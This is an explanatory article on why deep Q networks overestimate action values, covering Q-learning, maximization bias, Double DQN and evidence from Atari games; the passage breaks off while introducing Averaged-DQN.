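# Overestimated action values in deep Q networks: the evidence from deterministic games and what it means for trusting learned value estimates

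## What a deep Q network estimates and how it learns

A deep Q network is a neural network that learns to predict how much reward each action will lead to, so that a program can play a game by always taking the action with the highest prediction. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016; first circulated in 2015) found that these predictions were too high in all 49 Atari games they tested. The errors should have been small, because the games are deterministic and the network is flexible.

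### States, actions and values

Deep Q networks belong to reinforcement learning, a class of methods for tasks that require a sequence of decisions. In the usual setup, described in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent (the program that decides) interacts with an environment (here, the game). At each step the environment is in some *state*, the agent picks an *action*, and the environment returns a *reward*, which is a number, and a new state. A state should contain everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. In a *deterministic* environment, the same action in the same state always produces the same reward and next state.

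The agent's aim is to collect a lot of reward over time, and the quantity that measures this is the *return*: the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The next reward counts in full, the one after it counts γ times its size, the one after that γ², and so on:

$$R = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

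An *action value*, or Q-value, is the expected return from taking an action in a state and then following a given policy. The choice of policy matters a good deal, as a small example will show. A game has three states in a row, A, B and C, with two actions in each. In A and B, *advance* moves the agent to the next state and gives no reward. In C, it gives a reward of 10 and ends the game. *Quit* gives a reward of 1 and ends the game from any state. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

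The value of advancing in A depends on what the agent does afterwards. If it keeps advancing, it collects rewards of 0, 0 and 10, and the return is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If its policy is to quit on reaching C, it collects 0, 0 and 1, and the return is 0.81. The *optimal value* of an action is the highest value that any policy can give it, in this case 8.1. An agent that knew all the optimal values could play perfectly by following the *greedy policy*, which takes the highest-valued action in each state.

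So an estimate can equal the optimal value and still be a bad forecast of the agent's return. For example, 8.1 is the optimal value of advancing in A, but it is ten times the return of an agent that quits in C. From here on, *overestimation* means an estimated action value above the return that the policy in question achieves from that state and action.

### The Q-learning update

Watkins introduced Q-learning in his doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*. Its attraction, as Royal Holloway, a college of the University of London, describes it, is that an agent can in principle learn optimal control directly, without first building a model of how the environment works. It rests on an identity that optimal values obey, the Bellman equation. In a deterministic environment the identity is simple: the optimal value of an action equals the reward it brings plus γ times the optimal value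 of the best action in the next state. (In the chain, 9 for advancing in B is 0 plus 0.9 times the 10 available in C.)

The agent doesn't have the optimal values, of course. Q-learning puts the current estimates in their place. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, the agent computes a *target*,

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

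and moves its old estimate $Q(s,a)$ part of the way towards it. If the action ends the game, there is no next state and the target is the reward alone.

Suppose the agent keeps its estimates for the chain in a table, starts them all at 0, and moves each one halfway to its target. It advances from A through B and C, updating each estimate as it goes. In A and B the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, so those estimates don't change. In C the target is 10, so the estimate rises from 0 to 5. On the second pass, the target in B is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the estimate there rises to 2.25. The estimate in A first changes on the third pass.

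| Estimated value of advancing | in A | in B | in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pass 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| After pass 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| After pass 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| After pass 4 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| Optimal value | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

*Bootstrapping* means updating the estimate for one state from the estimate for the state that follows it. It lets the agent learn about a state without waiting for the game to end, and it passes a reward back along the chain of states to the decisions that led to it.

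Errors pass back in the same way. Suppose the table is correct except that the estimate for advancing in C is 12 instead of 10. The target for advancing in B is then 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 instead of 9. Once the estimate in B takes that value, the target in A becomes 9.72 instead of 8.1. The error of 2 in C has led to errors of 1.8 in B and 1.62 in A, even though the agent observed the correct reward and next state every time. The next visit to C will correct the estimate there, because the target in C is only the reward. The estimates in A and B will stay wrong until the agent updates them again after that.

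The error is multiplied by γ at each step backwards. With γ = 0.9, it fades fairly quickly. The Atari experiments used γ = 0.99, so 37% of an error remains after 100 steps.

When Q-learning stores its values in a table, it provably converges to the optimal values with probability 1, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. In a large task, the agent cannot do this.

### From a table to a network

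The Atari 2600 test bed is a set of games from a 1970s home console, which researchers run in an emulator through a software package called the Arcade Learning Environment. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, February 2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained a separate network on each of 49 of these games, using the same design and settings throughout. Their agents received the screen image, the score, the set of possible actions and (where a game has one) the count of remaining lives, but were not told what the actions did.

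A single screen doesn't fully describe the state of a game. A still picture of Pong, for example, shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Mnih and colleagues therefore shrank each frame to 84 by 84 brightness values and fed the network the last four frames together. Each input then contains 28,224 numbers, and a table with a row for every possible combination would be impossibly large. The network replaces that table. It has three layers that detect local patterns in the image, then a layer of 512 units, then one output for each of the 4 to 18 actions the game allows. Each output is the estimated value of its action, so the agent can run the network once on the current frames and choose the action with the highest estimate.

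Mnih and colleagues plotted these outputs for a sequence in Pong. As the ball travelled towards the agent's paddle, all actions had values of around 0.7. A little later, the value of "up" was still high, but the value of "down" had fallen to −0.9, because moving down would have made the agent miss the ball and receive a reward of −1.

During training, Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, so that one learning rate would suit games with very different scoring. The network therefore estimates the discounted sum of future clipped rewards, not the game score. Clipping also means that no accurate estimate can exceed 100, because with a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earned the maximum reward of 1 at every step forever would have a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

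Training works as it did for the chain, except that the algorithm slightly adjusts the network's weights instead of overwriting a table entry. The adjustment is made to reduce the squared difference between the target and the network's output for the action the agent took. Before the deep Q network (DQN), reinforcement learning with a neural network as the value function was notoriously unstable, and its estimates sometimes grew without limit. DQN uses two techniques to counter these problems.

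*Experience replay* is a memory of past steps, each stored as a state, action, reward and next state. The agent keeps the latest million steps and trains on small batches drawn from them at random. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a network that trained on them in order would see long runs of similar examples. The agent's estimates also affect what it experiences next, which can create a feedback loop. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), a forerunner of the *Nature* paper, gives the example of an agent whose best action is currently to move left, so its experience comes mostly from the left of the screen. If the estimates shift to favour moving right, the experience shifts too, and the network may keep reacting to changes that it caused itself. Replay smooths out these shifts by mixing experience from many earlier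 versions of the agent. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that performance deteriorated severely when the DeepMind team switched replay off.

Replay requires a learning rule that can use old data, because most of the records come from earlier versions of the agent, which had different weights and made different choices. Q-learning can use these records because its target depends on the reward, the next state and the action with the highest estimated value in that state, not on the action the agent actually took next.

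The *target network* addresses a different problem, a feedback loop between the estimates and their targets. In a table, raising the estimate for B leaves C unchanged, but a network uses the same weights for every screen, and successive screens look alike, so an update that raises the estimate for one state often raises the estimates for the next state too. The target includes those next-state estimates, so it also rises, and training toward it can raise the estimates again. The 2013 algorithm was open to this loop because it computed targets from the current weights. The *Nature* version took next-state estimates only from an older copy of the network, which it refreshed at intervals, so the target for any stored step stays fixed between refreshes. Van Hasselt and colleagues, who kept the *Nature* paper's settings, refreshed the copy every 10,000 steps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning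 For Economics* (2026) still lists the target network as one of the two innovations that stabilized DQN.

An agent that always took the greedy action while learning might never discover that an action it rates poorly is good. DQN uses *ε-greedy* exploration, in which the agent acts at random with probability ε and greedily otherwise. The *Nature* team started ε at 1, which is fully random play, and lowered it steadily to 0.1 over the first million steps. For the rest of training, about one decision in ten was random, but the targets were still computed as if the agent always chose the action with the highest estimated value. The policy that gathers the data therefore differs from the policy whose value is estimated, so anyone who compares estimates with achieved returns has to keep track of which policy achieved them.

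A full run lasts 50 million steps. Each step covers four frames, during which the agent repeats the same action, so a run lasts 200 million frames, or around 38 days of continuous play.

### Why the estimates are never exact during learning

An agent can still make many errors in estimating action values in a deterministic game, even though there is no randomness to average out. If the agent could observe the greedy policy's return from a given state and action even once, it would know their exact value under that policy.

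DQN instead trains on a reward plus an estimate of that return, and the estimate initially comes from a network with random weights. In the chain, the true reward in C took three passes to affect the estimate for A. The frozen copy slows this down further in DQN, because an improved estimate for one state can't enter its predecessor's target until the next refresh. A run of 50 million steps contains about 5,000 refreshes. Unlike a table, a network carries over what it learns about one screen to similar ones, which can speed up learning but also spreads errors to screens where the old estimate was fine.

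In the setup of van Hasselt and colleagues, the agent adds one record to the memory at each step, and the algorithm draws a batch of 32 records every four steps. On average, it uses each record only eight times before newer ones replace it, and each use changes the weights only slightly. Many of the screens the agent will face later are not in the memory, so the network has to extrapolate from the screens it was trained on.

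The values that the network is meant to estimate also change during training. They are the returns of the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimate in each state, so a change in the estimates can change the policy and its returns. The new policy takes the agent to different parts of the game, which changes the mix of states in the memory. In ordinary supervised learning, such as training a network to label photographs, the correct answers are fixed before training begins, but here each improvement in the network changes the targets it will train on later.

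Van Hasselt and colleagues list environmental noise, the limits of the function that represents the values, and this constant shifting as sources of error, and say the list is incomplete. Deterministic games remove only the noise. Van Hasselt and colleagues also point out that the true values are unknown at the start, so any method will be inaccurate while it is learning them. So throughout training, some estimates are too high and others too low, and the maximum in the target tends to select those that are too high.

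## Why the maximum of imperfect estimates is too high

An agent might estimate the values of three actions in a state as 0.6, −0.1 and −0.5 when each is truly worth 0. These errors average zero, but a Q-learning target uses the largest estimate, 0.6, as the value of the state, when the true value is 0. If the signs were reversed (−0.6, 0.1 and 0.5), the target would use 0.5, which is also too high.

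This effect is called *maximization bias* in reinforcement learning. It arises when an agent uses the same imperfect estimates both to choose the best option and to estimate its value. The agent tends to choose options whose estimates are too high, and it then uses those estimates in the target without correcting them.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the analyst should expect the recommended project to fall short of its estimate, even if the estimation method is unbiased for each project. Van Hasselt (2013) writes in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* that researchers have rediscovered this bias several times, in both economics and decision analysis.

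The proof, which Ben-Haim (2019) sets out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, is short. Call the option with the highest estimate the *pick* and the option with the highest true value the *best*. The pick's estimate is at least as high as the best's estimate, and the pick's true value is no higher than the best's true value. Therefore:

(pick's estimate − pick's true value) ≥ (best's estimate − best's true value)

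Which option is best doesn't depend on the estimates. So if the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero over many repetitions. The left-hand side, which Smith and Winkler call the disappointment, must therefore average at least zero. The argument holds whatever the shape of the error distribution, and the errors don't need to be independent.

The size of the overestimate depends partly on the number of options. In Smith and Winkler's basic example, all options have the same true value, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. More options bring more chances of a large positive error, although each extra option adds less to the overestimate than the one before.

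The bias is usually smaller when the errors are correlated. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, the maximum is too high 75% of the time. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the maximum is too high only half the time, and the bias disappears. A deep Q network computes all its action values with the same layers, so the values probably share some of their error. A shared error moves the maximum up or down by the same amount as every other value, so the upward bias comes only from the part of the error that differs between actions.

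Smith and Winkler propose pulling each estimate towards a prior expectation before comparing it with the others. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the prior probabilities, and an agent that starts from random weights has no obvious source for them.

### Errors from the approximation

Researchers in reinforcement learning had run into the problem thirteen years before it got this name. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to explain why Q-learning often failed when a neural network replaced the table, even in cases where the network could have represented good values. They modelled each estimate as the correct value plus an error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and ε, independently for each action. For $n$ actions with equal true values, they proved that the maximum is too high on average by

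$$\varepsilon \, \frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

One way to see where this comes from is to think of the errors as $n$ random points on a line of length 2ε. They cut the line into $n+1$ pieces, each with an average length of 2ε/(n+1). The highest point lies one piece below the top, at ε − 2ε/(n+1), which equals the formula above. For two actions the excess is a third of ε. For 4 actions, the fewest in the Atari games, it is 0.6ε, and for 18, the most, it is 0.89ε. The target discounts the next state's value, so it is too high by γ times this amount. (Theorem 2 in the 2015 paper by van Hasselt and colleagues is the same result for ε = 1.)

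The formula gives the largest average excess that errors of this kind can cause. The smallest is zero, which occurs when the best action's true value is more than 2ε above the second-best's. The ranges of their estimates then don't overlap, so the best action always has the highest estimate, and its errors average out.

The "noise" in this analysis is the function approximator's error, which can be present even when the environment is perfectly predictable. When Thrun and Schwartz derived conditions under which overestimation spoils the policy, they assumed deterministic transitions and explained in a footnote that this was only to simplify the presentation. An explanation that applies to deterministic games had therefore been in print for over twenty years when van Hasselt and colleagues tested the Atari agents.

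Thrun and Schwartz also worked out what happens when the excess recurs at every step. Suppose each maximum along a chain of states is too high by $b$, on top of any error that its estimates have already picked up from later states. An estimate $k$ steps before the end is then too high by

$$b\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^k),$$

which approaches $b\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ for a long chain. With γ = 0.99 the limit is 99 times $b$. If a game has four tied actions in every state and errors of up to 0.1 either way, $b$ is 0.06 and the estimates can end up almost 6 too high. That is an extreme case, since it needs ties and fresh errors all the way along, but it shows how bootstrapping can turn a small bias into a large one.

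In Thrun and Schwartz's experiments, a simulated robot with five actions had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. It received a reward of 1 at the goal and −1 for a collision, so no true value could exceed 1. They frequently saw learned values 10 or more above the correct ones when they used a network with radial basis hidden units and linear outputs, one of the six approximators they tried.

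### Errors from a random environment

In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt showed that Q-learning can overestimate badly when rewards are random, even with a table, which can represent any set of values exactly. His example was roulette. The agent can bet a dollar in 170 ways, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or stop the game and receive nothing. After each bet the agent returns to the same state, and the discount factor γ is 0.95.

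Van Hasselt ran 100,000 rounds in which the agent updated all 171 actions. With a learning rate inversely proportional to the number of updates, Q-learning's estimates for all the bets were between $22.63 and $22.67. With a more slowly falling rate, they were between $9.58 and $9.64. The correct values are slightly below zero, but a greedy policy using these estimates would have kept betting forever. Every bet is overestimated by a similar amount, not just a few lucky outliers, because every target contains the same inflated maximum over all 171 actions.

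More data reduces this kind of error, but slowly. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, analysed a state that leads to $k$ actions with the same average reward. The rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the agent tries each action $N$ times. They proved that the estimate one step earlier is too high on average by at least

$$\frac{\gamma\,\sigma\sqrt{\log k}}{\sqrt{\pi \log 2}\,\sqrt{N}}.$$

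Halving this bound takes four times as many tries. In a deterministic game, a single try shows the reward exactly, so σ and the bound are both zero. Any overestimation there must come from other errors, such as those of the approximator. Döring and colleagues left these errors out of their analysis because they considered independent noise, which Thrun and Schwartz had assumed, a rather special assumption. At any given moment, a trained network's errors are fixed numbers that may depend on each other in complicated ways.

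### A bound that needs no randomness

Theorem 1 of the 2015 paper avoids the assumption. Van Hasselt and colleagues consider a state with $m$ actions (at least two), all with the same true optimal value $V$. The estimates can be any numbers whose errors sum to zero, as long as they aren't all correct. Let $C$ be the mean of the squared errors. Then

$$\max_a Q(s,a) \;\ge\; V + \sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}.$$

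This statement holds with certainty for every set of errors that meets the conditions, whether the errors come from noise, a poor fit, old data or anything else.

The proof compares the largest error with the sum of the squares. Let $M$ be the largest error, and let $p$ be the number of actions whose error is zero or positive. Since the errors sum to zero and are not all zero, at least one is negative, so $p$ is at most $m-1$. The non-negative errors add up to at most $pM$, and their squares to at most $pM^2$. The negative errors have to cancel the positive ones, so their sizes also add up to at most $pM$, and their squares to at most $(pM)^2$. All the squares together are therefore at most

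$$pM^2 + p^2M^2 = p(p+1)M^2 \le m(m-1)M^2.$$

By definition they add up to $mC$. Hence $M^2$ is at least $C/(m-1)$, which is the theorem.

Suppose four actions have errors of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. The errors sum to zero, and the mean of their squares is $C$ = (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25)/4 = 0.75. According to the theorem, the maximum is too high by at least √(0.75/3) = 0.5, and here it is too high by exactly that amount. This is the mildest case, where several actions are slightly overestimated and one is greatly underestimated. If all four signs change, $C$ stays the same but the maximum is too high by 1.5.

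As in the earlier results, more actions normally mean a larger excess when the errors are random and independent, even though the lower bound shrinks as the number of actions grows. Van Hasselt and colleagues explain that the bound shrinks only because it describes the mildest case, which requires very particular errors.

If the errors don't sum to zero, we can subtract their average from each of them, apply the theorem to what remains, and add the average back. The theorem describes how differences between the actions' errors raise the maximum. It doesn't imply that every target is too high, because the maximum can be too low if all the estimates in a state are much too low.

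### When the actions are not tied

Both Theorem 1 and the 1993 formula assume that all actions in the state are equally good, which Smith and Winkler describe as, in a sense, the worst case. When the actions differ in value, the conclusion of Theorem 1 can fail. Suppose two actions have true values of 1 and 0, and their estimates have errors of −0.6 and 0.6. The estimates are then 0.4 and 0.6, so the maximum is below the best true value. But the agent will choose the second action and expect 0.6 from it, although its true value is 0.

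Overestimation can be measured as the highest estimate minus the true value of the best action, or as the highest estimate minus the true value of the action the agent picks. These two gaps behave differently in Smith and Winkler's figures for three options with unequal values, where the errors are again normal with a standard deviation of 1.

| Distance between neighbouring true values | Average gap to the picked option | Average gap to the best option | Chance of picking the best option |
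|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 92% |

The 2006 article gave 0.22 and 0.05 as the average gaps between the highest estimate and the true value of the picked option. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced these numbers to an error in their simulation and replaced them with 0.54 and 0.21. Calculating the mean of the highest estimate directly confirms that the withdrawn numbers are correct for the gap to the true value of the best option.

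Overestimation, as defined earlier, is measured against the return that the agent's policy achieves, which depends on the action it picks. Measured this way, nearly two thirds of the bias remains even when the true values of neighbouring actions differ by a full standard deviation of the error. The gap between the highest estimate and the true value of the best action shrinks much faster, so the assumption that actions are equally good matters more when comparing estimates with optimal values.

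A weaker form of Theorem 1 also holds when the true action values differ. If the worst action in a state is at most $d$ below the best, the maximum estimate exceeds the best true value by at least √(C/(m−1)) − $d$, because the most overestimated action has a true value at most $d$ below the best. This guarantees an overestimate only when $d$ is less than √(C/(m−1)).

How often that happens depends on the task. Thrun and Schwartz expected many near-ties in navigation, where different moves often lead to equally good places, and few in games, where the number of good moves is often small. Atari games seem to have many situations of both kinds. In Mnih and colleagues' Pong sequence, for example, the action values were nearly equal until the paddle had to move. An action lasts just four frames, so a single choice will often make little difference to the return.

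### An experiment with exact data

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested whether a flexible model trained on correct values would avoid overestimation. They used polynomials, which are simpler than networks but let one see exactly where the errors come from.

The state in this experiment is a single number, and each state has 10 actions with the same true value. In one version the true value is sin(s), and in the others it is 2exp(−s²), a smooth bump around zero. For each action, van Hasselt and colleagues fitted a polynomial to the true values at whole-number states from −6 to 6, leaving out two neighbouring states. The first action had no data at −5 and −4, the second had none at −4 and −3, and so on. They always included −6 and 6 so that no polynomial had to extrapolate. The procedure involves no noise, bootstrapping or random choice.

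They then took the highest of the ten estimates in each state. For both functions, this maximum was above the true value almost everywhere. In most whole-number states, two of the ten polynomials were fitted to data that lacked the correct value for that state. If just one of them rises above the true value in that gap, the maximum is too high, however accurate the other estimates are.

For the bump, van Hasselt and colleagues compared polynomials of degree 6 and degree 9. The degree-6 curves were not flexible enough to match the true values even at the states in their data. The degree-9 curves fit those states but overestimated more. A curve that bends enough to pass through all its data points can also swing widely where it has none. Each action's data has a gap in a different place, so the curves are wrong at different states, and the maximum takes the value of the highest curve at each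 state.

This rules out the simple argument that a bigger network will cure overestimation. Extra flexibility reduces the error on the training data, but the maximum also depends on the estimates for states and actions missing from that data. The experiment is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in practice, because it gives all the actions the same true value, fits each polynomial to only 11 data points, and uses high-degree polynomials, which tend to swing widely between points. A deep network may behave better, or at least differently, so the size of its errors has to be measured.

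### Choosing with one set of estimates and valuing with another

The bias arises because the same errors affect both the choice and the valuation. In his 2010 paper, van Hasselt proposed separating the two with a *double estimator*. It splits the data randomly into two halves and estimates every option's value separately from each half. The first set of estimates determines which option looks best, and the second supplies that option's value. An overestimate from the first half can still lead to a poor choice, but it no longer raises the value, because the second estimate doesn't share that error.

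If both sets of estimates are unbiased and independent, the double estimator is right on average about the option it picks. That option may be worse than the best one but never better, so the estimator's average can't exceed the best option's true value. The average is too low whenever there is some chance of picking a worse option, and the bias is zero when all options are tied.

The table above gives an idea of how much too low. When the three options are 1 apart, the picked option is on average 0.54 − 0.22 = 0.32 worse than the best one. A double estimator with errors of the same size would therefore be 0.32 too low as an estimate of the best option's value, where the ordinary maximum is 0.22 too high. As a forecast of what the picked option will deliver, though, the double estimator has no bias, and the ordinary maximum is 0.54 too high. (Keeping the errors the same size also takes twice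 as much data.)

*Double Q-learning*, in its original form, applies this idea to the Q-learning table. The agent keeps two tables, A and B, and at each step chooses at random which to update. If it updates A, it finds the action with the highest value in A for the next state, but takes the value of that action from B:

$$\text{target for A} = r + \gamma\, Q_B\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_A(s', a')\big).$$

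The two tables swap roles when the agent updates B. The agent can choose actions using the average of both tables, so it still benefits from all its experience. Van Hasselt proved that both tables converge to the optimal values under conditions similar to those for Q-learning.

In roulette, where almost all bets are equally bad, Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than Q-learning and showed no significant underestimation. Results were more mixed in a small grid world, where the agent received −12 or +10 at random for each step until it reached a goal worth 5. Double Q-learning earned much higher average rewards there, but after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting state was not much closer than Q-learning's to the optimal value of about 0.36.

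The second part of Theorem 1 gives a lower bound of zero on the absolute error of the Double Q-learning estimate, under the same conditions (tied actions, errors in the first set that sum to zero). To prove this, van Hasselt and colleagues give an example in which the second set happens to contain the correct value for the picked action. If that value were 5 too high, the estimate would be 5 too high. So errors in the first set don't force an error in the estimate, but the theorem puts no upper limit on the error and doesn't show that the estimate is unbiased. For the estimate to be unbiased, the second set has to be unbiased and independent of the choice of action.

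When van Hasselt and colleagues used a second set of polynomials in their experiment, the resulting estimates were on average much closer to the truth, though not exact. Independence is harder to achieve in a deep network. Double DQN, their adaptation of the method, takes its second set of estimates from the target network, which is only an older copy of the first network. According to *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021), underestimation can create several stable but non-optimal solutions when the updates are approximate, so learning may settle on the wrong values.

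### Why positive errors can last longer

Even without new errors, taking the maximum can prolong existing ones. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, studied how fast the initial errors in a Q-learning table shrink, and derived separate limits for overestimates and underestimates. The limit for overestimates is never faster than the limit for underestimates, and can be slower.

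The asymmetry arises because only the largest estimate in the next state enters the target. If an action's estimate is too low, another action may have a higher one, and the low estimate then has no effect on the target. The largest estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for an optimal action, so it can't be further below the true value than that estimate. But an estimate that is too high for any action, good or bad, can become the maximum and pass its error into the target.

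Lee gives an example with one state and two actions. Both actions give zero reward and lead back to the same state, so all true values are 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9 and the step size is 0.05. The agent starts with an estimate of −20 for the first action and 1 for the second, and it updates the first action nine times as often. If every update has its average effect, the negative error is gone after about 69 updates, while the positive error has shrunk by only about 3%. The target for the second action is 0.9 times its own estimate, so each update corrects very little. The first action's estimate rises past zero because its targets also use the second action's inflated estimate.

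This contrast comes partly from where the errors are placed. If the first action starts at 1 and the second at −20, both errors initially shrink by about half a percent per update. A positive error lasts longest in an action that the agent rarely updates. Lee cautions that the two rates are only upper bounds on the errors, so positive errors need not outlast negative ones in every run. Lee also cautions that the analysis doesn't prove that Q-learning's average error is positive. The analysis assumes that the agent stores its values in a table.

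## What was found in deterministic Atari games

The formulas and small examples above don't show how large a deep network's errors are in practice. To find out, van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN on Atari games and compared its estimates with the returns it achieved. They described these games as "in some ways" a best-case scenario for Q-learning, because a deep network is flexible enough that its approximation error could in principle become very small after enough training. The games are also deterministic, so random rewards and transitions can't push the estimates up.

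### What determinism covers

Neither the original Atari 2600 console nor the emulator has a source of random numbers. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) that the agent always starts a game in the same state and that, in almost all games, the same sequence of actions always leads to the same outcome.

The results of an algorithm called the Brute show how much an agent can gain from determinism. The Brute treats the whole history of actions and screens as the state and stores every history it has seen in a tree. One visit gives it the exact reward and next screen, so it can calculate the exact return of any path it has tried. It follows the best path found so far and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. After 50 million frames, it averaged 6,909 points in Asterix, compared with 3,501 for DQN, and 1,432 in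 Space Invaders, compared with 673 for DQN. In Freeway, however, it averaged only 1.1 points, compared with 32.2 for DQN.

An agent in a deterministic game can therefore get exact values, at least for paths it has already tried and can store. DQN gives up this exactness to generalize to positions it has never seen.

### How favourable the setting was

The emulator is deterministic, but the network receives only the last four frames, not the emulator's full state. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) points out that if a game requires memory of more than four frames, its future rewards depend on more than DQN's input.

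Suppose a game counts down to the next enemy's arrival without showing the countdown on the screen. Two situations with different countdowns can then produce the same four frames. Suppose the same action leads to a return of 10 in one situation and 0 in the other, and both are equally common. The network has to give one estimate for both, and the estimate with the smallest squared error is 5, which is 5 too low in the first situation and 5 too high in the second. Neither more training nor a larger network will help. During training, the targets for this input jump between high and low numbers, just as they would if the reward were random. Machado and colleagues say that stacking frames reduces this problem, but they don't claim that it removes it, so DQN's targets may still look noisy even when the game is deterministic.

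Two other sources of variation are weaker reasons to doubt calling the games deterministic. DQN explores with random actions during training, and test episodes begin with up to 30 idle moves, during which the game runs but the agent does nothing. These change which states the agent visits, but not what an action does in a given emulator state. Machado and colleagues report that the idle moves have no effect in Freeway.

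Limited data is a bigger problem, because the promise of a very small approximation error holds only in the long run. In van Hasselt and colleagues' polynomial experiment, even the flexible curves went wrong between data points. They call the experiment a typical learning setting in many ways, because a learner only ever has limited data.

Deterministic Atari games are a best case only in their lack of randomness. If DQN overestimates action values in these games, then overestimation doesn't require random rewards or transitions. But the bias could be smaller in other tasks, which may have fewer hidden variables or need less extrapolation.

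### Changing one term in the target

To test whether the maximum in the target was responsible, van Hasselt and colleagues needed a version of DQN that differed in nothing else. Write $Q$ for the current network and $Q^-$ for the target network. The DQN target takes the highest value in $Q^-$, which is the same as letting $Q^-$ choose an action and then letting $Q^-$ value it:

$$\text{DQN target} = r + \gamma\, Q^-\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q^-(s', a')\big).$$

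In *Double DQN*, the current network makes the choice:

$$\text{Double DQN target} = r + \gamma\, Q^-\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s', a')\big).$$

The only change is that the second $Q$ has no minus sign. The network, the replay memory, the way the target network is refreshed and the rest of the update stay the same. DQN already has both networks, so the change adds no parameters and very little computation.

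Suppose the next state offers three actions, with estimated values of 2.0, 2.6 and 1.9 in the target network and 2.4, 2.2 and 2.1 in the current network. With a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 0.99, the DQN target is 0.99 × 2.6 = 2.57. Double DQN selects the first action, which has the highest value in the current network, but uses that action's value from the target network, so its target is 0.99 × 2.0 = 1.98.

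For any given pair of networks, the Double DQN target can't be higher than the DQN target, because no action has a higher value in $Q^-$ than the maximum. The two targets are equal whenever the same action has the highest value in both networks. The new target can therefore reduce upward bias but can't remove all of it, since the target network may also overestimate the value of the action selected using the current network. That is quite likely, because the target network is an older copy of the current one. Immediately after each refresh, the networks are identical, so Double DQN and DQN have the same target. The current network then receives 2,500 weight updates over 10,000 steps before the next refresh.

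### Estimates and achieved returns

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained both algorithms with the settings that Mnih and colleagues had chosen for DQN. A run of 200 million frames took about a week on one graphics processor. They published value curves for six games. Each algorithm's curve shows the median of six runs that differed only in their random seeds.

At intervals during training, each agent played for 125,000 steps, and the value estimate was its highest action value in each state, averaged over the states it met. After training, the best version of each agent played several episodes, and the achieved return was the discounted return it collected from each state it visited, averaged over those states. If the estimates are unbiased, their curve should end near the level of the achieved returns. The match is only approximate because the best version of an agent isn't always the last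 one.

By the end of training, DQN's value estimates were well above the returns it achieved, while Double DQN's were much closer. Double DQN also often achieved higher returns, so in those games the gap shrank both because the estimates were lower and because the agent played better.

Van Hasselt and colleagues report overestimation in all 49 games, but they print no value estimates for the 43 games they didn't plot. The overestimation ranged from slight to extreme, so their abstract's phrase "substantial overestimations in some games" is a better summary of its size.

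Later work also found that overestimation varied between games. *Approximating two value functions instead of one* (2019) compares DQN's estimates during training with the discounted returns of a fully trained agent. In Pong, the estimates rose quickly, then fell back towards the achieved return. In Enduro, a racing game, they kept rising and moved further from it. The paper also says that Double DQN fully corrects the bias, which goes beyond the 2015 evidence. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that Double DQN's estimates were closer to the achieved returns, but acknowledged that the method doesn't fully separate choosing actions from valuing them.

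### Asterix and Wizard of Wor

Two of the six plotted games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, needed a logarithmic scale because DQN's estimates rose so high. In both games, DQN's score fell as its estimates climbed, starting at about the time the overestimation began. Double DQN was much more stable in both.

The timing alone doesn't show whether the overestimation or the drop in scores came first. A policy that gets worse has lower returns, so its value estimates would become too high even if they didn't change. But DQN's estimates rose while its scores fell, so worse play can't account for the whole gap between estimated and actual returns.

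Unstable learning could also explain both the inflated estimates and the poor play. Researchers have long known that learning can become unstable when an agent combines function approximation with data from a policy other than the one it is evaluating. Van Hasselt and colleagues reply that Double DQN learns from the same kind of data with the same kind of network and is still much more stable, so the cause must be the overestimation. This is good evidence that the collapse depends on how DQN selects the next action, but weaker evidence that the selection is the only cause. The two explanations can both be true, with the maximum biasing the estimates upwards and the network's shared weights amplifying that bias.

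Asterix has since become a standard case. *Averaged-DQN* (2016) reports that DQN's performance there levelled off after about 20 million frames and then gradually deteriorated. It splits the error of an estimate into three parts:

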